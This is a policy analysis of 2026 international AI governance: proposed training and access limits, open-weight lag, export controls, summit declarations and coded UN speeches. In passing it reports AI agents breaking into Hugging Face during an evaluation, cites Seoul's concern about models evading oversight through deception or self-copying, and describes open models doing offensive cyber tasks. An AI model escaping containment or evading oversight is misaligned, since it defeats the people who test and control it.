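Safety testing can delay foreigners more than anyone else, even though it looks like a limit on development. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. If a test takes 30 days and a bank in Oslo waits as long as a bank in Ohio, the delay is for safety. If the Oslo bank waits 90 days, the other 60 are a limit on access. An analyst should split the delay this way, because a government may accept the 30 days and object to the 60. Limit A would have the same problem if the outsiders could clear a model for use only in the developer's home country.

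A compute cap on new training runs favors states whose developers have already trained models above it. Suppose a treaty forbids new runs above 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25, so the cap would not yet bind any of them, let alone an Indian one. But a national project that uses 5 × 10^24 operations today and triples its computing every year would reach the cap within three years. xAI could keep Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate. India could therefore vote for the cap in 2026, when it would not restrict any Indian model, and regret the vote by 2029.

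The cap might hold latecomers back less than this suggests. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but it used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computing. Better algorithms let a latecomer get more from each operation, but they also make a fixed cap less effective at preventing dangerous models. The draft treaty restricts algorithm research for this reason, and a latecomer's diplomats should probably worry more about that clause than about the cap.

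They should also look at how the treaty would affect existing models. Since nobody can recall published weights, it would limit further training of them to 10^23 operations. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 240 billion tokens. Adapting a small model to Bulgarian would normally stay below the limit, but building an ambitious national version of a large model might exceed it. Although this rule limits development rather than access, part of the burden would fall on states that have never had a frontier developer.

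### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a publication ban depends partly on how soon an equally capable model becomes free to download. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

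Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lagged by four months in general capability in May and by six to seven months in cyber capability in October 2026. The true gaps may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Astra came out in September 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, one with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. I don't think negotiators should put much weight on those dates. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in the spring of 2026. Chinese developers have also become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of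 recent models, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model.

### Accepting A if B is dropped

The table of positions shows that non-developer states want A and dislike B, so a coalition of them could offer to support A if the frontier states give up B. However, dropping B could undo the risk reduction from A.

Suppose a model carries 10 units of risk: 4 from accidents while the developer holds the model, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, and 6 from misuse by others after release. If A halves both, the total falls to 5. Now suppose B is gone and the developer publishes the weights. Users can strip out the safeguards, so the risk of misuse returns to 6 and the total rises to 8. The coalition keeps only 2 of the 5 units of risk reduction, both from preventing accidents. If the developer keeps the weights private, as OpenAI did with Astra, the coalition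 keeps all 5.

The share of developers covered matters even more. If A binds only American companies, a Chinese developer can publish a comparable model some months later, and neither A nor an American ban on publishing weights will stop it. If A binds Chinese developers too, it partly achieves B's purpose, because nobody can train such a model further until outsiders have cleared its safeguards. As worded, though, A covers training and internal use but not publication. Negotiators could close this gap by having the outsiders clear the form of release as well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

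India might call this, in effect, a ban on publishing weights, and for models above the trigger it often would be. Whether it is worth insisting on depends on how much open weights help attackers and defenders.

Supporters of open models point out that users can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on them without fear that a provider will change or withdraw them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), argues that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. That argument is stronger for people in countries such as Malawi or Poland. Open models are also cheap. One simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. They can also be used for defense, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive,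 Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Critics reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web also cites Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can patch or withdraw a closed model if they find a problem, but nobody can withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

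For a model that can attack a defended network unaided, the critics have the better case. A mistake is permanent, and defenders can get most of what they need from a closed model under supervision. But this argument applies only to defenders who are allowed to use the closed model, and B's licences could exclude those in Oslo and Lilongwe. The two parts of B therefore undermine each other. A coalition would do better to offer support for A and for checks on publication in return for dropping the licences. That would protect Malawi better than the simpler trade, though India would be harder to persuade.

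### Opposition to export controls is not opposition to safety

A government may object to limits on access to AI models for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are. Analysts often classify a government's statements as "for" or "against" AI safety and count them, but this method fails when the statements are objections of this kind.

The November chip rule requires licences for Malaysia and the other four added countries, and the stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted. It exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore buy chips that a Malaysian-owned one would need a licence for, and train the same model on them, so a Malaysian minister who objects to this is objecting to a rule about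 ownership.

The United States loosened its own export controls in January 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Anyone who classifies opposition to export controls as opposition to safety would have to classify this change as an American move against safety.

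The wording of an objection usually shows whether it concerns development or diffusion. Objections to training, testing or pauses concern development, while those about "access", "technology transfer" or "unilateral" and "discriminatory" measures concern diffusion. If the wording is ambiguous, the test is whether the objection would disappear if the rule treated the developer's own citizens the same way. If it would, the objection concerns diffusion. Pakistan's 2026 warning at the UN about gatekeeping needs this check before anyone counts it as support for looser thresholds.

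One text can also contain both positions. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, complains that Sweden depends on models that a foreign government can cut off, but also argues for a say in how developers train and test those models and how fast development goes. Coding only the complaint about dependence would misclassify the paper on Limit A. The IDAIS red lines statement requires human approval before an AI system improves itself, which is a limit on development, but also calls for "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models and for broad access to the benefits. A government could consistently accept the approval requirement and broad access to benefits while rejecting the limits on distribution.

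The reverse mistake is to count support for access limits as support for safety. ChinaTalk, for example, interprets the frontier-model part of China's draft as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Each statement therefore needs two codes, one for limits on development and one for limits on access. If a government criticizes access limits without mentioning development limits, its development code should be blank.

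## Comparing the AI summit declarations as more states signed

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, and each ended with a joint text. The number of countries that signed rose from 28 to 90, while the warnings of catastrophe disappeared. The hosts, the agenda and American policy also changed over the same period, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that wider participation loosens thresholds.

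The four texts are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published; the Paris statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025); and the New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of signatories. The table classifies countries by their World Bank income group at the time of each summit.

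| Summit | Countries that signed | Low- or middle-income countries among them | Words on catastrophic harm | Thresholds | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | 10 (36%) | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | 9 (33%) | "severe risks", with two examples | A plan to identify them before the Paris summit | None |
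| Paris, February 2025 | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | 18 (31%) | None | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agency | About 41 (46%) | None | None | None; the word "voluntary" appears ten times |

At Bletchley, governments said that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But they didn't propose a level of ability at which a developer would have to act, and they left each country to build its own policies.

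The ministers at Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic" but were more specific about two dangerous abilities, which were helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or unauthorised self-copying. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also recognised a role for themselves in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models. That is the closest any of the four texts comes to Limit A, but the ministers' examples of severe risk did not include Limit A's trigger, attacks on computer networks.

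The Paris statement contains no threshold proposals. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul, but focused mostly on access, jobs, energy and market concentration. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Governments had made only a plan in Seoul, so none of them broke an obligation by letting it lapse.

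Comparing the declarations by word count can mislead. A table in an essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, lists 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. But the Seoul figure comes from a separate leaders' declaration that only ten countries and the EU agreed to, none of them a developing country (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). An analyst who relies on that declaration will conclude that India and Kenya took no part in the Seoul work on safety, although their ministers agreed to the plan for thresholds a day later.

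### What governments agreed in New Delhi

India announced 88 endorsements at the close of its summit, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and Colombia joined later. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice by reporting them in addition to 92 countries.

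The United States, China, Russia and the UK all signed. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley, and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, are not on the list, but their absence doesn't show that they objected. Norway signed in Paris and New Delhi. Malawi, the poor country whose interests seemed to favour Limit A, signed none of the four texts, so the texts provide no direct evidence about it.

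India organised the declaration around seven pillars: skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Most concern the spread of AI. Signatories took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter separately. Signatories also expressed support for open-source applications "where appropriate".

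The New Delhi declaration's passage on security is only about 100 words long. Signatories recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks, whereas the New Delhi text said that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

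Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, also signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures, particularly underrepresented ones. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that the data is due by the next summit. The tests might reveal safeguards that work in English and fail in Chichewa, one of Malawi's main languages, but the stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible. Neither promise defines a dangerous level of capability or requires a company to stop anything.

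### Safety work that the declaration leaves out

India did more on safety than its declaration suggests. Singh and colleagues report that the working group behind the security passage was called "Safe and Trusted AI". It proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. In the declaration, the heading became "Secure and Trusted AI", and governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" that offers tools, benchmarks and good practice to everyone. The two commons are almost certainly the same project, with "safety" removed from the name.

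IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a guidance note on AI governance and a document on child safety among the summit's official results. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also called for responsible frameworks for governing AI at the summit, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *India AI summit*.

The commons is an attempt at joint safety work by countries that could not easily do it alone. Testing a frontier model is expensive, and Singh and colleagues note that large companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. If the commons succeeds, experts from Kenya or Bangladesh might eventually be among the outsiders who clear models under Limit A. But the commons does not show that India wants developers to stop at any particular level. An analyst should record it as support for testing and leave India's position on mandatory clearance blank.

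### What changed after the draft of 10 February

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for the member states' delegates, contains a full draft of the declaration from nine days before the summit, with a blank space for the number of countries. The final version corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to the British spelling, adds a comma, and fills in the names of the signatories. The security passage is the same word for word, so bargaining at the summit did not weaken it.

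The Indian government delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* in Khaleej Times. The delay added signatories but didn't change the content. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia signed a finished text, so their participation doesn't explain its weakness.

The draft of 10 February was already marked "revised", however, so any argument over catastrophic risk could have been about an earlier version. There may also have been no argument. TIME reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said he expected at least 70 signatories. A drafter who wants 70 signatures will tend to leave out anything that might deter a government from signing. In that case, wider participation would have weakened the text even though no developing country had asked for weaker wording.

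### American policy and the refusals in Paris

The wording on catastrophic risk weakened as participation grew. The two texts with the fewest signatories contain the strongest language, and the one with the most contains the weakest. But American policy changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, which could explain much of the pattern.

The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice president urged governments to concentrate on AI's opportunities and criticised European regulation. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement. It signed in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Dawn reported. Brookings (2026) interprets the signature to mean that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation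 while opposing formal global structures.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was harsher, telling AFP that broad endorsement, especially by the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The US signature doesn't prove that American diplomats weakened the text, because India may have chosen mild wording for its own reasons. But if the New Delhi text went only as far as its least willing signatory would accept, that signatory was more likely to be the United States, which hosts most of the frontier developers, than a country such as Nepal or Tanzania. The text would then be evidence of what happens when a developer state has to agree, but not much evidence of what non-developer states would write on their own.

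Developer states were also dropping the word "safety" from the names of their own AI institutes, and developing countries had no part in those decisions. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement probably came too late to affect it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments approved endorsing the statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The United States could still have pressed for weaker wording in private before that date. The UK, by contrast, might have signed a stronger statement, since it complained that the text did not go far enough on national security and offered too little clarity on global governance.

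The US and UK refusals to sign in Paris may have mattered more a year later, in New Delhi. The New Delhi drafters knew that the United States was willing to refuse, and winning back both countries would look like a diplomatic success for India, which is how Singh and colleagues describe it. The UK signed the New Delhi text although it says little more about national security than the Paris statement did, which suggests that stronger language on the subject had not been a firm condition for signing in Paris.

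### The hosts' own agendas

Each host also chose its summit's focus. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and produced a declaration on safety. The second summit, co-chaired by South Korea and Britain, had safety, innovation and inclusivity as its priorities and kept the British concern with severe risk. The French summit centred on AI in the public interest, according to the AI Now Institute (2026). The summit's statement promoted open models, which suits France, where Mistral is based.

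The host's agenda explains the Paris text better than the influence of developing countries does. The biggest loss of content came at Paris, where the declaration dropped both the descriptions of severe risk and the plan for thresholds. Yet low- and middle-income countries made up a slightly smaller share of the signatories than at Bletchley. Their number doubled from Seoul, but so did the number of rich signatories. However, India co-chaired the summit with France, so one developing country had more influence than these shares suggest.

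The New Delhi summit is harder to interpret because the host was a developing country. In the months before the summit, India steered discussion away from frontier AI and its risks, towards practical uses and the concerns of the Global South. Singh and colleagues describe this as a "third way" between the major AI powers. India's agenda should be counted as part of the effect of participation rather than as a separate explanation, because choosing the agenda is about the strongest form of participation a summit offers. If states without frontier developers gained a real say over thresholds, some of them would chair meetings and write first drafts.

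However, India is only one such state, and it is unusual in hoping to host a frontier developer. Investors announced more than $200 billion of AI spending around its summit. India's government therefore has more reason than Malawi's to avoid talk of catastrophe.

### Developing countries that had already signed

A varied group of developing countries has accepted strong language on catastrophe, at least when it was not binding and somebody else had drafted it. Ten low- and middle-income countries signed the Bletchley Declaration: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. All but Brazil and China then signed the Seoul statement with its plan for thresholds, and Mexico joined them.

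These countries may not be typical, since Britain chose whom to invite. A better check is to follow the same governments from one text to the next. Eighteen countries signed all four texts, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Ukraine, Germany, Japan and Canada. They first signed a warning of catastrophe, then a plan for thresholds, and finally a declaration without the word "risk". New signatories alone cannot explain why governments that had supported the stronger language accepted its removal. The rich countries in this group had as many chances to object as the poor ones.

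The most plausible reading is that most of these governments sign whatever the host proposes, as long as it commits them to little. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of the host's views than of their own. India is the one developing country whose conduct reveals more about its own position. It accepted language on catastrophe when other countries hosted but left it out when it was the host, so it seems to tolerate limits on dangerous models without making them a priority.

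### How far to move an estimate

If the number of signatories had no effect on the wording, four texts would still have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in exact order from fewest signatories and strongest language to most signatories and weakest language. The real chance of a coincidence is higher because anything else that changed steadily after 2024 would produce much the same order. The texts are also not independent, since each host started from the previous summit's work.

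Before looking at the summits, an estimator might think it 50% likely that giving non-developer states more say weakens language on catastrophe. The pattern in the four texts was perhaps 70% likely if this is true and still perhaps 50% likely if it isn't, since the new American policy and the French agenda could also have produced it. Her estimate should then rise from 50% to 58%. A rise to 90% would require the pattern to be nine times as likely if participation weakens language as if it doesn't, which is hard to believe when there are two good rival explanations.

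The estimate also covers only the declarations' language. None of the four texts contained a trigger level, a required response and a penalty, so the later summits did not loosen a working limit. A government could leave Limit A out of a declaration about economic development without ever voting against it. The texts are somewhat more informative about Limit B. The Paris and New Delhi signatories endorsed open models or wider access to AI, which fits the expectation that most of them would oppose that limit.

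Earlier drafts of the New Delhi declaration, marked with each government's proposed changes, would be more useful evidence than another declaration from a fifth summit. If they showed that Kenya or Brazil had asked India to remove a sentence on catastrophic risk, they would greatly strengthen the case that wider participation loosens limits. If the United States had made the request, the weak text would instead be evidence about a developer state's influence.

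## Reading what governments said at the United Nations in 2026

In September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022. Bangladesh's foreign minister gave these figures as he closed the debate, The Straits Times reported. A speech is in one way better evidence of a government's views than a signature on a summit declaration, because the government's own officials write the speech, while a summit's host can choose the declaration's wording. But a speech is easier to misread, because a minister can discuss AI at length without taking a position on any limit.

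### Coding a statement

Four questions turn a speech into something an estimator can use:

1. Does the speaker name a catastrophic risk?
2. Does the speaker back a binding limit?
3. Is that limit on building models or on access to them?
4. What does the government ask for in return?

Coders usually get the first question wrong by counting any mention of danger, even job losses or inequality. On binding limits, words such as "governance" and "framework" cause problems because they could describe either a treaty with inspectors or a voluntary code. If the coder can't say who would have to do what, the answer should stay blank.

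To separate building from access, the coder can reuse the test for objections to export controls. An objection concerns access if it would disappear once the rule treated everyone alike. A government's request may be a condition of its support or just a wish. A minister who supports a pause "provided that" poor countries get access to models has made access a condition. One who asks for regulation and, some paragraphs later, for computing power may want each whether or not the other is granted.

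The coder then marks the speech as tighter, looser or neither. To decide quickly, the coder can imagine the government voting for Limit A, and then against it. If neither vote would contradict the speech, the coder marks it as neither. Two people should code each speech separately. If they disagree about more than one or two speeches in ten, at least one of them is probably coding tone instead of content.

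### Ten speeches from September

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects short quotations from eleven governments. The table codes nine of those governments and adds Belize, which The Straits Times quoted. A dash means the quotation does not answer the question, though the speaker may well have answered it elsewhere in the speech.

| State | Catastrophic risk | Binding limit | Building or access | Request | Direction |
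|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | – | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously | Slower building; worried about access | No "gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies | Tighter, on a condition |
| Nigeria | Mentions war; rejects "paranoia" | – | – | – | Looser, in tone |
| Türkiye | – | Wants a UN convention, contents unstated | – | – | Neither |
| Barbados | – | Wants rules, force unstated | – | A chance for every state to shape them | Neither |
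| DR Congo | – | – | Access | A fund for capacity-building; a role in setting standards | Neither |
| South Africa | – | – | Mentions rules on both | An African role in those rules; more processing of its minerals at home | Neither |
| Bangladesh | – | – | Access | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | Neither |
| Belize | Mentions exposed critical systems | – | – | Less dependence on foreign technology and rules | Neither |
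| India | – | – | Building | Freedom for each nation to develop its own models | Neither |
| Argentina | – | Opposes regulating in advance | Building | – | Looser |

Of the ten statements, one leans toward tighter thresholds, two lean toward looser ones, and seven fit neither. In the quoted passages, no government mentions a catastrophe caused by AI, and only Türkiye asks for a binding agreement. All ten countries are non-developer states, and all but Barbados are developing countries by income.

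The count depends somewhat on the coder. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", which is plainly hostile to talk of risk. But he named no rule that Nigeria would oppose, and the uses he praised, such as health care and farming, do not need a model that can break into defended networks. A strict coder would move Nigeria to "neither", bringing that group to eight. A lenient coder might count Türkiye as tighter because a convention binds those who ratify it, though President Erdoğan's convention could contain Limit A, a guarantee of technology transfer, or both.

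Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He objected to a small number of countries or companies controlling access. That objection would not apply to a pause that bound every developer and left existing models on sale to everyone, so Pakistan could support Limit A and reject Limit B without contradicting him. How far it supports a pause is less clear, since Jahangir and Hendrix write in one place that Pakistan "backed" calls to pace frontier AI and in another that it takes them seriously.

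India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. He could accept Limit A today because its trigger is far above anything India has trained. If an Indian laboratory came close to the trigger, India could use his words to argue for an exemption.

The speeches are more useful for Limit B than for Limit A, where they mostly leave the question open. Pakistan, DR Congo and Bangladesh either asked for wider access or warned about others controlling it. Both positions are hard to reconcile with licences for foreign users, which matches the prediction based on these countries' material interests.

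The ten speeches are also only 8% of the 128, and journalists chose them, presumably because they were quotable. Seven of the ten fit neither direction, but that proportion may not hold for the other speeches.

### The Security Council meeting

The heads of two American companies were more specific about catastrophe than any of the ten governments. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of "a risk to humanity as a whole" at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. He wanted governments to agree on a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, test models against shared standards and improve verification. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

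The foreign ministers of Britain and France wanted more public control, and the French minister called for an international framework. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, while the United States opposed a global regulatory body.

Dar gave his warning about gatekeeping at this meeting, and DR Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that they "did not adequately participate in shaping". Hürriyet Daily News quotes no developing country apart from China, so a coder who relied on it could miss both statements. On the same day, DR Congo's prime minister told the General Assembly that "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a fund for capacity-building. Since both ministers stressed exclusion, they were probably expressing a settled position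 on who should write the rules, but their statements don't show how strict DR Congo would make them.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Two days before the council met, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. Its signatories warned that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" if governments and companies do not manage them properly. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

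The phrase about thresholds goes further than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders set no trigger level, and the only stated consequence of a model crossing a threshold is a meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and leaves the technical thresholds to later negotiation.

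It would also apply later than Limit A, since the leaders asked only for tests before deployment. They justified their appeal partly by recent cases of AI systems escaping from tests. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives the example of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. Requiring more evaluation before release would not have prevented the break-in unless the evaluators also had to contain the model securely.

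Twenty-two leaders had signed at the launch. The list contains both Finland's president and its prime minister, and also the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries:

- Low- or middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye.
- High-income: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

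Five of the 20 (25%) are therefore developing countries by the World Bank's 2025 income groups, although Türkiye is close to the cutoff. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich but belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, so including them raises the count to eight.

Press reports are a poor source for such counts. The Jakarta Post mentions leaders of "more than 20 countries". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries a day after the launch. Another country could have joined by then, or Finland could have been counted twice.

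The share of developing countries is lower than at any of the four AI summits, and the text is stronger than the last two summit declarations. This seems to support the view that wider participation weakens texts, but two states without frontier developers wrote this one. The United States and China, which host most of the frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. The split at launch was more between developer and non-developer states than between rich and poor ones. Norway's leading role is surprising, because its estimated gains and losses put its preferred ceiling only slightly below a developer state's.

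These signatures are stronger evidence than those on the summit declarations, because no summit host was collecting them and the American president was loudly dismissing AI risk that same week. Kenya's is the weakest evidence of the five because Kenya had also signed all four summit texts. South Africa's is stronger because the country was not on the New Delhi list.

South Africa and Türkiye also show how much a coder can miss by reading only speeches. South Africa's foreign minister spoke about Africa's role and its minerals, which fits neither tighter nor looser thresholds. But three days earlier, his president had signed an appeal for mandatory testing, which Türkiye's foreign minister also signed. If the signatures count, three of the ten governments lean toward tighter thresholds, two lean toward looser ones, and five fit neither.

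### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

A much wider group of governments had discussed AI in Geneva in July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If participation by itself leads governments to favour stricter or looser thresholds, this meeting was a good place to look for the effect.

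Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, as ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports. (ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency, and the other groups it consulted included companies, academics and civil society.)

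This is weaker evidence for looser thresholds than it seems. ITU's release gives no percentages and does not separate rich governments from poor ones. "Safety" may include child protection and fraud as well as catastrophe. A government can also want something it does not rank first. Malawi, for example, could rank training for its officials first and still vote for Limit A. The difference still fits the earlier suspicion that governments give more weight to AI's benefits than their populations' interests would justify, though companies and academics are not a representative sample of the population.

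UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points of convergence that the co-chairs found. Participants agreed that AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging social, economic and technical implications; that closing gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure requires investment; that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection; and that nobody can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet. None of these points concerns catastrophic capability, and the closest is a remark that opportunities need weighing against risks.

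The UN's scientific panel had warned a week earlier that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, and Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD (2026). The co-chairs recorded only what they saw as common ground, so their list does not show whether some governments objected to language on catastrophe or few raised it.

Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, made a more specific proposal. In the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session, she asked for shared terms, comparable risk classifications and tests in many languages, as steps towards countries recognising one another's tests. She argued that whoever has the most computing power also influences which risks people measure and which institutions may certify a model as safe. Her argument is directly relevant to Limit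 A, which depends on "outsiders" without specifying who they are. If only American and British institutes can test a frontier model, Costa Rica's government might support the limit but dispute who gets to clear the models.

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is short and complete, so a coder can record what it omits. The statement does not mention catastrophic risk or any limit on dangerous models. In it, the South Centre favours open-source AI, which conflicts with Limit B, and asks for money, training and a part in setting safety approaches. It wanted only the sharing of knowledge and technology to be mandatory.

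After the summits, the example estimator put a 58% chance on the claim that giving non-developer states more say weakens language on catastrophe. She might judge that an appeal like the Finnish and Norwegian one was 40% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, which would lower her estimate to 48%. She might then judge that a meeting as wide as Geneva's was 80% likely to leave catastrophe out of its common ground if the claim is true and 55% likely if it is false, which would raise her estimate to 57%. These inputs are guesses, but no reasonable guesses would settle whether the claim is true, because one piece of evidence counts against it, the other counts for it, and neither is strong.

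### Four types of developing state

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a different way to predict what a government will say. It sorts developing states into four types by their capacity, such as computing power, research and regulators, and by what they want from AI governance. The speeches and signatures of September are a rough test of these types.

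| Type | Cai and Guan's examples | What members did in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | DR Congo asked for a fund; Nigeria rejected "paranoia"; Kenya and South Africa signed the call |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Singapore signed the call |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | India defended national models; the Emirates signed the call |
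| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Barbados wanted every state to shape the rules; Belize warned against rules "designed elsewhere" |

The types predict governments' requests fairly well. DR Congo made the requests expected of a development-first state, and Jaishankar's speech could serve as a definition of the sovereignty-shaping type. The types are much worse at predicting positions on limits. Nigeria and South Africa share a type but leaned in opposite directions. So did India and the Emirates, which also share a type, if India's defence of national models counts as a reservation about outside limits.

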